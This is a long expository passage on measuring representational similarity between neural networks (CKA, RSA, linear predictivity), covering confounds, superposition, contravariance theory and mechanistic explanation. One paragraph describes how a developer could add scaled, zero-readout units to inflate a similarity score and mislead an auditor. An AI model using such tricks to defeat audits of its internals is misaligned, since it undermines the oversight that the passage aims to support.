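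Researchers who know about a confound can try to subtract it. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) did this for the similarity of the raw inputs in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. Two photographs with similar pixels tend to produce similar activations in the first few layers of any network, even one with scrambled weights. To correct CKA for this, they made a table of inner products between the raw photographs, found the multiple of it that best fitted the matching table for each network's activations, and subtracted that multiple before computing the score.

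The problem appeared in a comparison of the first layers of several networks on 20 photographs. Two networks with heavy random noise added to their weights had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a fine-tuned version of it. After the correction, the scores were 0.43 for the noisy pair and 0.72 for the trained network and its fine-tuned version.

In a larger test, Cui and colleagues checked whether networks trained on two different photo collections scored reliably higher than randomized networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, all 50 pairs of trained networks did so with corrected CKA. With uncorrected CKA, either none or 28% did, depending on how the researchers randomized the weights. In the last four blocks, almost none did, even with corrected CKA. The correction may not be at fault, because the trained networks may really differ that much in their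 later layers, but the method remains unproven for those layers.

Regression can remove only confounds that someone has identified and measured, and Dujmović and colleagues point out that experimenters usually don't know which confounds natural photographs contain. Regression also removes part of any feature that correlates with the confound. If texture distances and shape distances correlate at 0.9, regressing out texture also removes 81% of the variance in the shape distances.

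A confound in the probe set can affect every measure, so using several helps less than it might seem. Ramirez (2026) goes further in *Why “Convergent Evidence” and “Representational Similarity Analysis” Fail as Methodological Principles*, rejecting agreement between methods as a general standard of evidence.

A better remedy is to choose inputs on which the features come apart. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* argues that researchers who want to use RSA to compare networks with people will have to manipulate images for this purpose. The same can be done with text. Suppose a layer in one language model registers only whether a request has a harmful purpose, and a layer in another registers only whether it contains an alarming word. If the probe set contains only violent requests and recipes, the two features always go together, and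 the models' distances correlate perfectly. An auditor could instead cross the features:

| Prompt | Harmful purpose | Alarming word |
|---|---|---|
| How can I kill my neighbor? | Yes | Yes |
| How can I get into my neighbor's house while she is away? | Yes | No |
| How do I kill a frozen program? | No | Yes |
| How do I bake bread? | No | No |

On these four prompts, the distances correlate at −0.5, and linear CKA is 0.

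Such a design tests only the features that someone thought to cross. Dujmović and colleagues also recommend using inputs for which two models make contrasting predictions, which relies less on guessing the right features in advance. Both approaches are easier with AI models than with brains because an auditor can run as many prompts as she likes.

### Features with unequal variance

If one of two crossed features accounts for more of the variance, as shape did in network B, the two do not influence the score equally. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) investigated whether the variance a feature accounts for reflects its importance to what a network does.

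They trained small networks on strings of 32 zeros and ones to report two features at once. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Each feature determined one output, and the networks learned to report both perfectly, so the two mattered equally to behavior. A follow-up, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one for about 5%. Because CKA squares variances, a tenfold gap in variance can become a hundredfold gap in influence on the score.

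The network did use the weaker signal. When the researchers shifted the activations along the direction for the hard feature, the network changed its answer about that feature but not about the easy one. Changing the answer about the hard feature also took a smaller shift than changing the answer about the easy one.

Two things cause most of the gap. First, networks learn easy features first, and features learned first tend to account for more variance. Second, networks can compute hard features in several ways, which spreads the related activity over more directions. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and counted all the activity related to its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

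Rare features took up less variance than common ones, and in transformers, so did features that came later in the output than those that came earlier. Features that were easier to learn usually took up more variance, but there were exceptions. In one experiment, a ResNet (a type of convolutional network) represented shape more strongly than color, although it learned color more easily. Some combinations of training settings also slightly reversed the usual pattern.

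These differences can produce misleading RSA scores. A network trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. In some cases, a network trained on hard tasks looked more like one trained on easier tasks with the same inputs than like another network trained on the same hard tasks.

Networks that do the same task can still get such low scores. For example, two networks can each compute whether exactly one of two switches is on. The first has one hidden unit for "at least one is on" and another for "both are on," and subtracts the second unit from the first. The second network has one hidden unit for "only the left is on" and another for "only the right is on," and adds them. Their outputs are always identical, but the first network has the same hidden activations whichever single switch is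 on, while the second has the same hidden activations when both are on as when both are off. Across the four possible inputs, the two sets of squared distances have a Pearson correlation of −1, and linear CKA is 0.2.

Lampinen and colleagues don't conclude that such comparisons are useless. The network trained on both features looks like the one trained on the easy feature because the two do share a computation, but researchers could mistake that shared computation for everything the network does. They also doubt that a different measure would solve the problem, because one that ignored variance would give noise as much influence as real features. Researchers can confirm that a feature matters by intervening on it, but they usually choose which features to test with tools that favor high variance, so they may never test the low-variance ones.

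Most of these experiments used small networks and artificial tasks. If large language models behave the same way, the features that matter most to an auditor may be among the weakest. For example, developers usually wait until late in training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and they use a small fraction of its training data to do it. Deciding whether a request is dangerous can also be complicated.

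### The same features, mixed differently

Two models can also have the same features and still get a low score. Networks seem to represent more features than they have units by encoding features as overlapping patterns across many units. This arrangement, called superposition, can work because only a few features are active at once.

*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) studies how superposition affects measures that match individual units across networks. If a unit in one network responds to a single feature, and its best match in the other responds equally to n unrelated features including that one, their correlation is only 1/√n, or 0.58 for three features. If both networks mix features in pairs but pair them differently, the best match has a correlation of 0.5.

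Longon and colleagues tested this by training small networks to compress 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 units. Copies with different starting weights mixed the features differently. They then used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to re-express activations as a longer list of features, most of them inactive for any given input. Comparing these lists instead of the units brought the score close to 1 for the copies with 32 units but lowered it for those with 8, perhaps because the 8-unit copies had few features in common.

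The same step raised the scores between deep layers of image classifiers but lowered them in an intermediate layer of one design. It also improved linear predictions of human brain scans, by 13.9% for one network and 3.5% for another.

CKA and RSA with Euclidean distances are unaffected by rotations of the features, but fitting 1,000 features into 100 units takes compression, which a rotation cannot do. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of compression lowers RSA, linear CKA and linear predictivity. When the features' activation patterns overlap, inputs with different features can produce similar activations, and the mixture determines which inputs do so. If each network mixes n independent features of equal strength at random into m units, CKA is approximately m/(m + n). Two such networks that each hold the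 same 1,000 features in 100 units would score about 0.09.

Similarity scores can rank pairs of networks in the wrong order. In simulations, some pairs that shared only part of their features scored higher than a pair with identical features, because the networks in that pair compressed their features more. This compression doesn't necessarily destroy information, because rarely active features can still be recovered from the activations.

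Random, unrelated mixtures are a worst case. Networks with similar design and training may mix their features in similar ways, and Liu and colleagues note that some prominent features, such as faces, have dedicated cells in different individuals and species. They also tested pairs of pretrained image models and found that sparse features from one model usually predicted the other's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. But they trained the autoencoders on both models together and rewarded them for reconstructing each model's activations from the other's features, which may account for part of the improvement.

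Liu and colleagues do not fault the standard measures for comparing activity, but they think people who want to know about features should compare features directly. Sparse autoencoders are currently the most practical way to do this, although autoencoders trained on the same data can find different features. Lampinen and colleagues add that sparse autoencoders may miss features with low variance.

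### Dogs, cars and the choice of inputs

The 2026 Re-Align Challenge, part of a workshop on comparing representations, directly tested how much the choice of inputs affects measured similarity. In one track, entrants chose 1,000 images to make about 141 vision models look as different as possible, measured by the average CKA over all pairs.

The winners used only photographs of dogs and their wild relatives, as they explain in Re-Align's *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*. When a probe set contains dogs, cars and furniture, the differences between those categories account for most of the variance. Every competent classifier separates the categories, so every pair of models gets a high score, whatever features the models use. With only dogs, the score depends on how each model arranges one dog relative to another, which differs between designs. According to the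 winners, convolutional networks group images by texture and background, while transformers group them by pose and outline.

The winners' images brought the average CKA down to 0.45. An entry far down the leaderboard averaged 0.61 for the same models, so the choice of images alone made a difference of 0.16. The dogs were not the only cause, because the winners also searched 6,250 candidate photographs for the combination that most reduced CKA among 25 stand-in models.

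A related paper, *Dogs aren't Cars*, found that the models with the lowest capacity appear most similar when the images span many categories. It attributes this to such models having little room for anything beyond the category distinctions that any competent classifier makes. If so, two small models could look alike on a mixed probe set without having much else in common. However, the challenge scores are averages over all pairs, so they are better evidence that the overall level of similarity depends on the inputs than that the ranking of particular pairs does.

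The winners recommend probe sets from a single narrow category. However, photographs of dogs alone cannot show whether two models distinguish dogs from cars in the same way, so the right inputs depend on which difference matters. If an auditor compared a new language model with an older one using a mixture of recipes, legal questions and computer code, any two competent models would probably get a high similarity score. A set of dangerous and harmless chemistry questions, with alarming words equally common in both groups, would be a better test of whether the new model still distinguishes the dangerous ones.

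## Whether the same function requires the same representation

Networks A and B in the colored-shapes example hold the same information, but CKA gives them only 0.78. With suitable readouts, they would also compute exactly the same function. The simplest setting in which to see how far this can go is a two-layer linear network, which has no activation function. It multiplies the input x by a matrix of weights W₁ to get the hidden activations, then multiplies those by W₂ to get the output:

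y = W₂W₁x

Let Q be any invertible matrix, meaning that another matrix, Q⁻¹, undoes its effect. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations from W₁x to QW₁x. The output becomes W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x, which equals the original W₂W₁x for every input x because Q⁻¹ cancels Q.

Suppose the input consists of a shape s and a color c, each +1 or −1, and the network must output both unchanged. Network A can do this with hidden units that hold s and c. Multiplying those units by a matrix Q with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) gives new hidden units that hold 2s + c and s + c. The new readout uses the inverse of Q, which has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). It recovers s by subtracting the second unit from the first, and c by doubling the second and subtracting the first.

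| Input | Hidden layer of A | Hidden layer after Q | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (1, 1) | (3, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Blue circle | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Red square | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| Blue square | (−1, −1) | (−3, −2) | (−1, −1) |

The blue circle and the red square share no features, and no pair is farther apart in A. Applying Q makes them the closest pair. Linear CKA between the two hidden layers is 0.72, and RSA (Pearson, on squared distances) is 0.41. Other choices of Q lower both scores further. If one network triples the shape unit and another triples the color unit, their CKA is 0.22 and their RSA is −0.32. With a factor of 10 instead of 3, CKA falls to 0.02.

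Linear predictivity would give a perfect score in all these cases, because the fitted map can undo Q. But hidden layers can carry information that the task doesn't need. If the input included an object's size, one network might keep size in a third hidden unit with a readout weight of zero, while another dropped it. The second network's hidden units could not be used to predict that third unit, even though both networks compute the same function.

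### Four kinds of solution

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out all the weight settings that minimize training error in a two-layer linear network whose hidden layer is wide enough not to be a bottleneck. They call these settings the solution manifold and pick out four kinds of solution on it, three of which each also minimize something else. In the table, the size of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries.

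| Solution | What it also minimizes | Is the hidden geometry fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | No |
| Least-squares | The size of the overall map W₂W₁ | No |
| Minimum representation-norm | The size of the hidden activations plus the size of W₂ | Yes |
| Minimum weight-norm | The size of W₁ plus the size of W₂ | Yes |

Least-squares solutions don't determine the geometry because their extra condition constrains only the product W₂W₁, which Q doesn't change. The last two conditions depend on each layer's weights separately. In network A, the squared weights of both layers add up to 4. Tripling the shape unit raises the total to 11.1, and the Q in the table above raises it to 14. No Q brings the total below 4, and only rotations and reflections keep it at 4. Those don't change CKA or RSA with Euclidean distances.

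The two fixed geometries generally differ. Braun and colleagues trained networks to place 16 items, such as a pea, in a hierarchy of categories. Each item's input was a random vector. In the minimum representation-norm solution, items closer together in the hierarchy had more similar hidden activations. In the minimum weight-norm solution, the hidden activations reflected both the hierarchy and chance similarities among the input vectors. Braun and colleagues also found a general solution in which the hidden activations of the 16 items formed the outline of an elephant.

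They call a geometry "task-specific" if the training data fully determine it and "task-agnostic" if it depends on the particular weights. To test how this difference affects the usual measures, they changed networks' weights at random along the solution manifold, which left the outputs on the training data unchanged. RSA scores involving task-agnostic networks went up and down unpredictably, whether or not the two networks had the same function, while scores between task-specific networks stayed constant. Linear predictivity was slightly higher on average for networks with the same function, but whether the networks were task-specific or task-agnostic mattered more. Among networks with the same function, scores were lowest when predicting a task-agnostic network from a task-specific one, because the task-agnostic network contains extra information. The demonstration was very small, with four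 training examples and scores computed on the same examples used to fit the map, so it shows that these effects can occur but gives little idea of how often they do.

### Why noise in the weights matters

If so many geometries can support the same function, it is puzzling that brains and trained networks often have ones that reflect the structure of their tasks. Braun and colleagues looked for an advantage that would favor such geometries. Good generalization can't be the reason in these networks, because the error on new inputs depends only on W₂W₁, which doesn't determine the hidden layer's geometry. Robustness to input noise can't be the reason either. That noise passes through the whole network and adds error in proportion to the size of W₂W₁, so robustness to it favors least-squares solutions, which can still have many different geometries.

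Noise in the weights is different because it affects each layer separately. The hidden activations multiply any error in the readout weights, and the readout weights multiply any error in the first layer. With suitably scaled noise, the expected added error is proportional to the size of the hidden activations plus the size of W₂, and the minimum representation-norm solution minimizes this sum. A linear network that is maximally robust to weight noise must therefore have a task-specific geometry. In the colored-shapes example, small random errors in every weight add about 2.8 times as much squared error in network B as in network A.

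This gives a possible reason for brains to have task-specific representations, since synapse strengths fluctuate. An AI model's stored weights don't fluctuate, but training often favors small weights, either through an explicit penalty or because gradient descent started from small ones. Braun and colleagues regard this as a tendency of training, so researchers would have to justify assuming it in each case before treating similar geometry as evidence of similar function.

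### Elephants in a nonlinear network

Real networks are nonlinear, and no one has a full description of their solutions. Braun and colleagues therefore trained a network with 1,024 hidden ReLU units to recognize handwritten digits. A ReLU unit leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. They then adjusted the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images, laid out as a grid, formed a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every image in the training set the same label. The constraint covered only those labels, so the network's exact outputs and its labels for new images could change.

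A ReLU network's outputs also stay exactly the same if a researcher doubles the weights into a unit and halves the weights out of it, splits a unit into two copies that divide its outgoing weights between them, or adds a unit that the next layer ignores. These changes were enough to give the digit network a task-agnostic geometry. They also made the network more sensitive to noise added to its weights, as the linear theory would suggest, although the noise did less damage to duplicated units because their errors partly averaged out.

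Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, show that in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of the changes that preserve a network's function consists of adding, duplicating and scaling features. Some features are essential, and every version of the network that these changes produce must include them in some form. The others are auxiliary, because they either don't affect the output or have effects that can be compensated for elsewhere in the network, but RSA counts them along with the essential features.

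They then fixed a function and a reference table, such as one from a brain recording, and worked out the range of RSA scores that different implementations of the function could get. In ReLU networks, the range widens as hidden units are added, up to a limit that doesn't depend on the function. If the probe set is small compared with the number of input dimensions, as it often is for photographs with thousands of pixels, the full range runs from almost −1 to almost 1. For a probe set of 1,000 images, the formula guarantees the full range only with about half a million more hidden units than the function needs. Narrower networks allow some of this variation, but how much depends on the case.

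Theiss and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the versions of a network that have the smallest total weights all share the same geometry, however many units they have. In these versions, the auxiliary features disappear, and each essential feature counts toward the geometry in proportion to its contribution to the output.

### What identical outputs reveal

A language model's function does constrain the representation in its last layer. The model scores each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) with a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, then converts the scores to probabilities. The difference between the log-probabilities of two tokens is therefore also a weighted sum of those activations. If two models give identical probabilities to every token after every text, these sums are equal in both models. If enough tokens have weights that are independent of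 one another, it follows that one model's activations are a linear function of the other's.

"Enough" means at least one more token than the layer has dimensions. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and a layer with on the order of a thousand dimensions. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) examine whether this known result still holds when the probabilities are only nearly identical. It does not hold if "nearly identical" means that the distributions have a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

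Suppose two image classifiers are both 99.99% sure that a photograph shows a cat, and one ranks dog second while the other ranks truck second. Their output probabilities are almost the same, but the photograph's activations lie toward those for dogs in one classifier and toward those for trucks in the other. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the divergence between two models' output probabilities can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map relates their last layers. They also trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and found pairs that performed about equally well but had quite dissimilar representations, apparently for this reason.

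They propose another distance, based on how log-probabilities vary, under which close outputs do guarantee that the last layers are similar up to a linear map. Unlikely answers therefore matter. Two models that agree on the top answer to every question could still differ internally, and their full lists of log-probabilities would be much better evidence of internal similarity. Language models may have less of this problem than confident classifiers, since there are often many plausible next words. Even an exact match in log-probabilities would only show that the last layers match up to a linear map, and such a map can lower CKA and RSA as much as Q does.

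### When similar representations go with different functions

Networks with the same representation can also compute different functions. Suppose two copies of a network have different readouts, so that one reports shape and the other color. Their hidden layers are identical, so every similarity measure gives those layers a perfect score, but the networks' outputs are unrelated.

Theiss and colleagues show how to get nearly the same result in a network that started with a different hidden layer. Their method adds units that copy the reference network's features, sets their readout weights to zero, and scales them up until they account for most of the activity. The RSA score against the reference then approaches 1, while the altered network still computes its original function. A developer could inflate a similarity score this way without further training. An auditor could easily find units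 with zero readout weights, but groups of units whose effects cancel would be harder to spot.

*Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) examines whether such mismatches arise in ordinary training, when nobody has planned them. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. The models had to predict which type of bracket would close next. A good solution tracks the nesting depth, and these models did so in a part of the second layer that the researchers could identify in advance, which made that part a promising place to look for a link between representation and behavior.

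They trained three models from different starting weights at each of five widths, from 16 to 256. All of them became nearly perfect on new strings of the familiar depth. On strings nested deeper than any in training, the wider models had higher CKA with each other but made the same prediction less often. Chance similarity also rises with width, which may explain part of the CKA trend but not why the predictions diverged. Similarity in another component, the output of the second layer's MLP (a small network that processes each position separately), followed the agreement in predictions more closely, even though the original component had been chosen using a detailed understanding of the solution.

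*Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* reports experiments in which researchers removed parts of networks and compared the change in similarity scores with the change in performance. All the similarity measures tested were more sensitive to what a linear readout could recover from a layer than to how well the network itself performed.

Two networks with identical representations can also differ in how they would change with more training. The update to an output-layer weight is proportional to the incoming activation multiplied by the output error. For example, two copies of network A could have the same four output labels (circle, square, red, blue), with one copy trained on shape and the other on color. If each copy's error counts only its own task's labels, the first copy's output-layer updates affect only the weights into "circle" and "square," and the second's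 affect only those into "red" and "blue." The two copies therefore update entirely different output weights, even though their representations start with a CKA of 1.

In *The Geometry of Updates*, Sweeney (2026) uses a case of this kind to prove that no measure computed from activations alone can determine how similar two tasks' updates to the output layer will be. In one experiment with language models, the tasks had identical activations and differed only in the words used as labels. Activation similarity identified the best source of training data 20% of the time, no better than chance, while a measure that included the errors identified it 66.7% of the time. The theorem covers only the output layer, and the difference between the updates comes from the labels. Sweeney adds that CKA can still be informative in other conditions.

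### Why hard tasks might leave few solutions

None of this shows that training produces the whole range of possible solutions. In 2024, Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed the contravariance principle, which holds that for networks of a given size, harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions are likely to be more alike. A network can solve a task with two inputs in many ways, but there might be few ways to recognize a thousand kinds of object in natural photographs. If so, the toy examples above would be misleading because their tasks are so simple.

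The principle was informal and did not define difficulty or the number of solutions. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Aran Nayebi turn a version of it into theorems. By the first theorem, if two networks agree up to a linear map (plus a possible constant) at two adjacent layers, their individual units must also match, up to a change of scale. The comparison uses each unit's summed input, before the activation function.

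The argument for ReLU relies on the bend in the activation function where a unit's summed input is zero. The unit's output is flat below that point and rises above it. If the next layer uses the unit, that layer's sums bend at the same inputs. A linear map cannot create or remove a bend, so the second network's next layer must bend at those inputs too, and one of that network's units must therefore have a sum of zero there. Two linear functions that are zero in exactly the same places are multiples of each other, so the two units match.

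This is why Q is harmless in a linear network and not in a ReLU network. Mixing s and c into 2s + c moves the bend to different inputs, and no later linear map can move it back. (Scaling by a positive number leaves the bend where it is, so networks A and B are still allowed.)

The result applies only to units that are "used." A unit is used if the task's inputs fall on both sides of its bend and the next layer gives it some weight. Yamins and Nayebi define a task's difficulty, for a given layer, as the smallest number of used units that a network of that design needs there to reach a given level of performance. Dividing that number by the layer's width gives the minimum share of units that must match. If a layer has 1,000 units and the task requires 900, at least 90% of them have a counterpart in the other network. If the task requires 50, the theorem guarantees counterparts for only 5%.

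The second theorem requires agreement up to a linear map at only one late layer. Unit-by-unit agreement then spreads back through the earlier layers, which Yamins and Nayebi call "zippering," because a mismatch in an early layer would put bends in the wrong places, and these would show up later. Each layer must be minimal, meaning roughly that no unit's contribution can be reproduced by the others. The weights must also avoid exceptional combinations in which different early layers happen to produce the same later one. These combinations make up a vanishingly small share of all possible weights, but training doesn't pick weights at random. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether training favors these exceptions, though they see no reason to expect it.

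Both theorems have approximate versions, since real networks never agree perfectly. In the second, a mismatch at the late layer can grow by some factor with each step back. If it doubled each time, ten steps would multiply it about a thousandfold, and the guarantee would be useful only if the late layers agreed almost exactly. No one has yet calculated these factors for standard designs.

Some experiments fit the theory. Thobani and colleagues found that copies of a network diverge at each activation function and then reconverge, as one would expect if the network needs the bends in its activation functions to do its task. *Contravariance Theory* also cites a study by Huang and colleagues in which recurrent networks trained on harder tasks had more similar dynamics but less similar weights.

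### Why raw RSA and CKA are not covered

The theorems determine which units two networks share, but not how many copies of each unit a network has or how strongly the units respond. Duplicating A's shape unit lowers CKA, even though the set of distinct units stays the same and a linear map still converts each version exactly into the other. Two networks can therefore fully satisfy the theory and get almost any RSA score.

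Yamins and Nayebi respond by building on work by Theiss and colleagues. They split the table of similarities into a core that the task determines and a remainder due to copies, scaling and unused features, and describe ways to remove the remainder before comparing. The same kind of theorem that holds for the units then holds for the core. The inference also works in the other direction, without any correction. A linear CKA close enough to 1 guarantees a good match up to rotation and scaling, and such a match at each of two adjacent layers provides the linear agreement that the first theorem needs. So under this theory a low CKA may mean very little, even though a near-perfect one is informative.

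They predict from this that, among networks that all perform well, linear predictivity should track behavior better than raw RSA or CKA does. Bo and colleagues found the reverse, but their collection included untrained networks, to which the theory doesn't apply. Repeating the comparison with only competent models would test the theory fairly and help auditors choose between the measures.

### Where the theory applies in a transformer

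A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each block adds to it through two branches. The attention branch moves information between tokens, using several components called heads. The MLP branch passes each token's numbers through a hidden layer with a nonlinear activation function. The unit-level theorem holds for the hidden units of the MLP branch because the activation function acts on each one separately.

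An attention head determines which tokens to attend to by multiplying one set of numbers, the queries, by another, the keys. As with the Q trick, multiplying the queries by an invertible matrix and the keys by a matching inverse changes both sets but not their product. Two models that compute the same function therefore need not have the same queries and keys, but each head's attention pattern and output should match if no other head or group of heads reproduces what that head does.

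The residual stream has no activation function. In an idealized transformer, every branch reads from it and writes to it through linear maps, so one could mix all its coordinates and adjust those maps to compensate. A linear map could therefore relate two models' streams exactly even if none of their coordinates match. This linear relationship can still extend back to earlier points in the stream, although the normalization step in real transformers complicates this. Yamins and Nayebi construct a case in which two blocks have identical outputs but no linear map relates their inputs.

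Kapoor and colleagues (2025) looked for matching coordinates in vision transformers and had little success. According to *Contravariance Theory*, this is because they searched the residual stream, where the theory doesn't predict any. That explanation came after the result, so a better test would be to run the same search on the same models' MLP branches.

### Are trained networks close to minimal?

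Theiss and colleagues object that a harder task reduces the number of possible solutions only if the network stays the same size. Developers build bigger models for harder tasks, and the extra units may keep the number of solutions as large as before. If they are right, difficulty alone can't explain why networks come to resemble each other, and something about training, such as a preference for small weights, must be part of the explanation.

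Yamins and Nayebi reply that a network can have more parameters than necessary without having unused units. The relevant ratio is the number of units a task requires in a layer divided by the layer's width, and they expect it to be moderate or high in real networks. They point out that larger language models keep getting better at prediction, which suggests that the added capacity is useful. This is reasonable evidence against most units being idle, but weaker evidence that nearly all of them are required, since a model could improve with size even if a quarter of its units duplicated others or contributed little.

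The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Theiss and colleagues find that requiring the smallest weights can restore a unique geometry, and Yamins and Nayebi assume minimal networks from the start. Both therefore accept that function alone doesn't determine the representation, but that function plus some kind of economy can. How economical trained networks are remains an empirical question.

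To help answer this question, researchers could retrain a model several times, narrowing one layer further each time, and note the width at which performance starts to fall. They could also remove units from a trained model one at a time and plot the loss, though a unit with a duplicate would seem unnecessary until its duplicate was removed too. Both experiments would need to measure performance on the whole training task. When Ding and colleagues deleted components from BERT's last layer, they tracked a single easy task, so their results show little about how much of the layer general language use requires.

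Matching units across separately trained copies would provide another check. If two copies agreed closely up to a linear map at adjacent layers but only 20% of their MLP units matched, then by the theory's reasoning the task could require no more than about 20% of those units. A 90% match would strongly support contravariance, at least for that design and task. The noise experiments with the digit network are a small piece of evidence that training is economical, because the trained network withstood noise in its weights better than its inflated versions did. But the experiments compared it only with versions that the researchers had deliberately made worse, so they don't show how far it was from the best.

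Even perfectly economical networks might not satisfy the theory's other premise, that their representations at a late layer agree up to a linear map. Theiss and colleagues trained ReLU networks on the two-switch task described earlier (is exactly one switch on?), using just two hidden units, both of which the task requires. Training produced two families of solutions with nearly uncorrelated geometries. Both families gave the right answers for the task's four inputs but computed different functions between those inputs. Harder tasks have far more inputs and should leave less room for such differences. But Nielsen and colleagues found that two image classifiers can both do well on a task and still have dissimilar representations in their last layer, in which case the theory has no late-layer agreement to extend to earlier layers.

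## What it takes to show a shared mechanism

Even if every unit in one network has a counterpart in another, the two networks share a mechanism only if the matching units also play the same causal roles. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says that a mechanistic explanation identifies a system's parts, the causal interactions between them, and the organization through which they produce the behavior. RSA, CKA and linear predictivity can help to find corresponding parts, but they can't show how those parts affect one another, because they use only records of which activations occurred together. To learn that, a researcher has to change one part and observe the effect on the others.

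Whether two systems have the same mechanism also depends on how finely we describe it. Ruth, the taxi driver who plans from a map in her head, starts at her current position and works outward until she reaches the destination. Her colleague Ines starts at the destination and works back. Both plan from a map, so at that level they share a mechanism, and both can find a way around a closed bridge. At a finer level their mechanisms differ. After a wrong turn, Ines already knows the way from many of the nearby streets, while Ruth has to plan again.

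### When a model counts as a mechanism

Philosophers have argued about the right level of description for models of the brain. In 2011, David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed that a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to the parts, activities and organization of the real mechanism, and the dependencies among its variables correspond to causal relations among those parts. They called this requirement model-to-mechanism mapping. Artificial networks seem to fail it because their units don't fire in spikes and their training doesn't much resemble learning in a brain.

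Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, reply that every model leaves details out, and so does every neuroscientist who averages a cell's spikes over time. To limit how much a model may leave out, they require it to be runnable, or able to do the task itself on new inputs. A diagram that treats each visual area as a single box is too coarse because it can't recognize a photograph. They also require the map from model to brain to be the same kind that is needed to match one animal's brain to another's, a requirement Thobani and colleagues later adopted too. For the higher visual areas, Cao and Yamins provisionally take this to be a linear map.

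Together these requirements exclude some models that predict well. Researchers have trained a seven-layer network to reproduce the output of a detailed simulation of one neuron. Cao and Yamins reject it as a mechanistic model because its layers correspond to nothing inside the cell. They would also reject an enormous network with a single hidden layer, even if it recognized objects perfectly, because it has no stages to match with the brain's.

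Convolutional networks do much better. Their layers match the order of the visual areas, and a linear map from the late layers explains about half the variance in the responses of IT neurons. Using unpublished data, Cao and Yamins estimate that this rises to 87% after accounting for differences between animals. They conclude that such networks can be reasonably good mechanistic models of the ventral stream, though they expect better models to need additions such as feedback connections.

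This evidence describes activity at each stage, but showing a shared mechanism requires evidence of how one stage produces the next. Matches at several successive stages make it more plausible that the steps between them are similar, but confounded features such as texture and shape could produce a match at every stage. A more direct test would be to alter activity in V4, make the corresponding change in the model, and check whether the model predicts what happens in IT.

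In *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, Grujičić (2024) challenges the evidence from RSA. Correlation distance ignores the average strength of a response, while Euclidean distance counts it. The mechanism depends partly on whether later brain areas use that strength to tell objects apart, so analysts who choose different distances are in effect comparing different mechanisms. The choice can change the conclusion. In one study, researchers scanned people looking at faces turned to various angles to test whether cells in a face-selective area prefer a single view or respond alike to mirror-image views. With correlation distance, the scans favored the single-view account, but with Euclidean distance, both accounts fitted.

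Grujičić argues that researchers rarely check which distance measure is relevant to recognizing objects, so a high RSA score does not show which mechanism is at work. Grujičić adds that current networks have too few biological constraints to serve even as a useful sketch of how the brain might recognize objects.

Cao and Yamins can answer that they rest their case mainly on linear maps. They also have a principled way to choose the map, by using comparisons between animals, while RSA users have no equivalent for choosing a distance. But many different designs predict IT about equally well through linear maps, so choosing a map doesn't settle which design is right. The two sides agree that an abstract model can describe a mechanism. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* points out that people who think deep networks explain vision can also admit that the explanation is incomplete. They still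 disagree about how much the present evidence shows, and Grujičić regards intervening on neural populations as the best way to find out which properties matter.

### Adding on a clock face

Small networks that do arithmetic should be an easier case, since researchers can inspect every weight. Modular addition works like a clock, where 10 plus 3 is 1 because the count starts again after 12. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do it with 59 numbers instead of 12, and concluded in *The Clock and the Pizza* that different networks had learned different algorithms.

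Both algorithms start by placing the two numbers on a circle. In the one that Zhong and colleagues call the clock, the network adds the angles. On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The total is 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, where the 1 is.

In the pizza algorithm, the network instead finds the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is on a line through the center at 15 degrees. The midpoint of 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, is on the same line, on the other side of the center. Every sum has its own line, so the network can get the answer by finding the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of a pizza.

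| | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| What the network does with the two points | Adds their angles | Averages their positions |
| Nonlinear operation it needs | Multiplication | Absolute value |
| Where it has trouble | No particular pairs | Numbers on opposite sides of the circle |

The pizza method can't distinguish the sums of different pairs of opposite numbers, because the midpoint of every such pair is the center, which lies on every line. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums are 8 and 10. The trained networks solve this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on the next.

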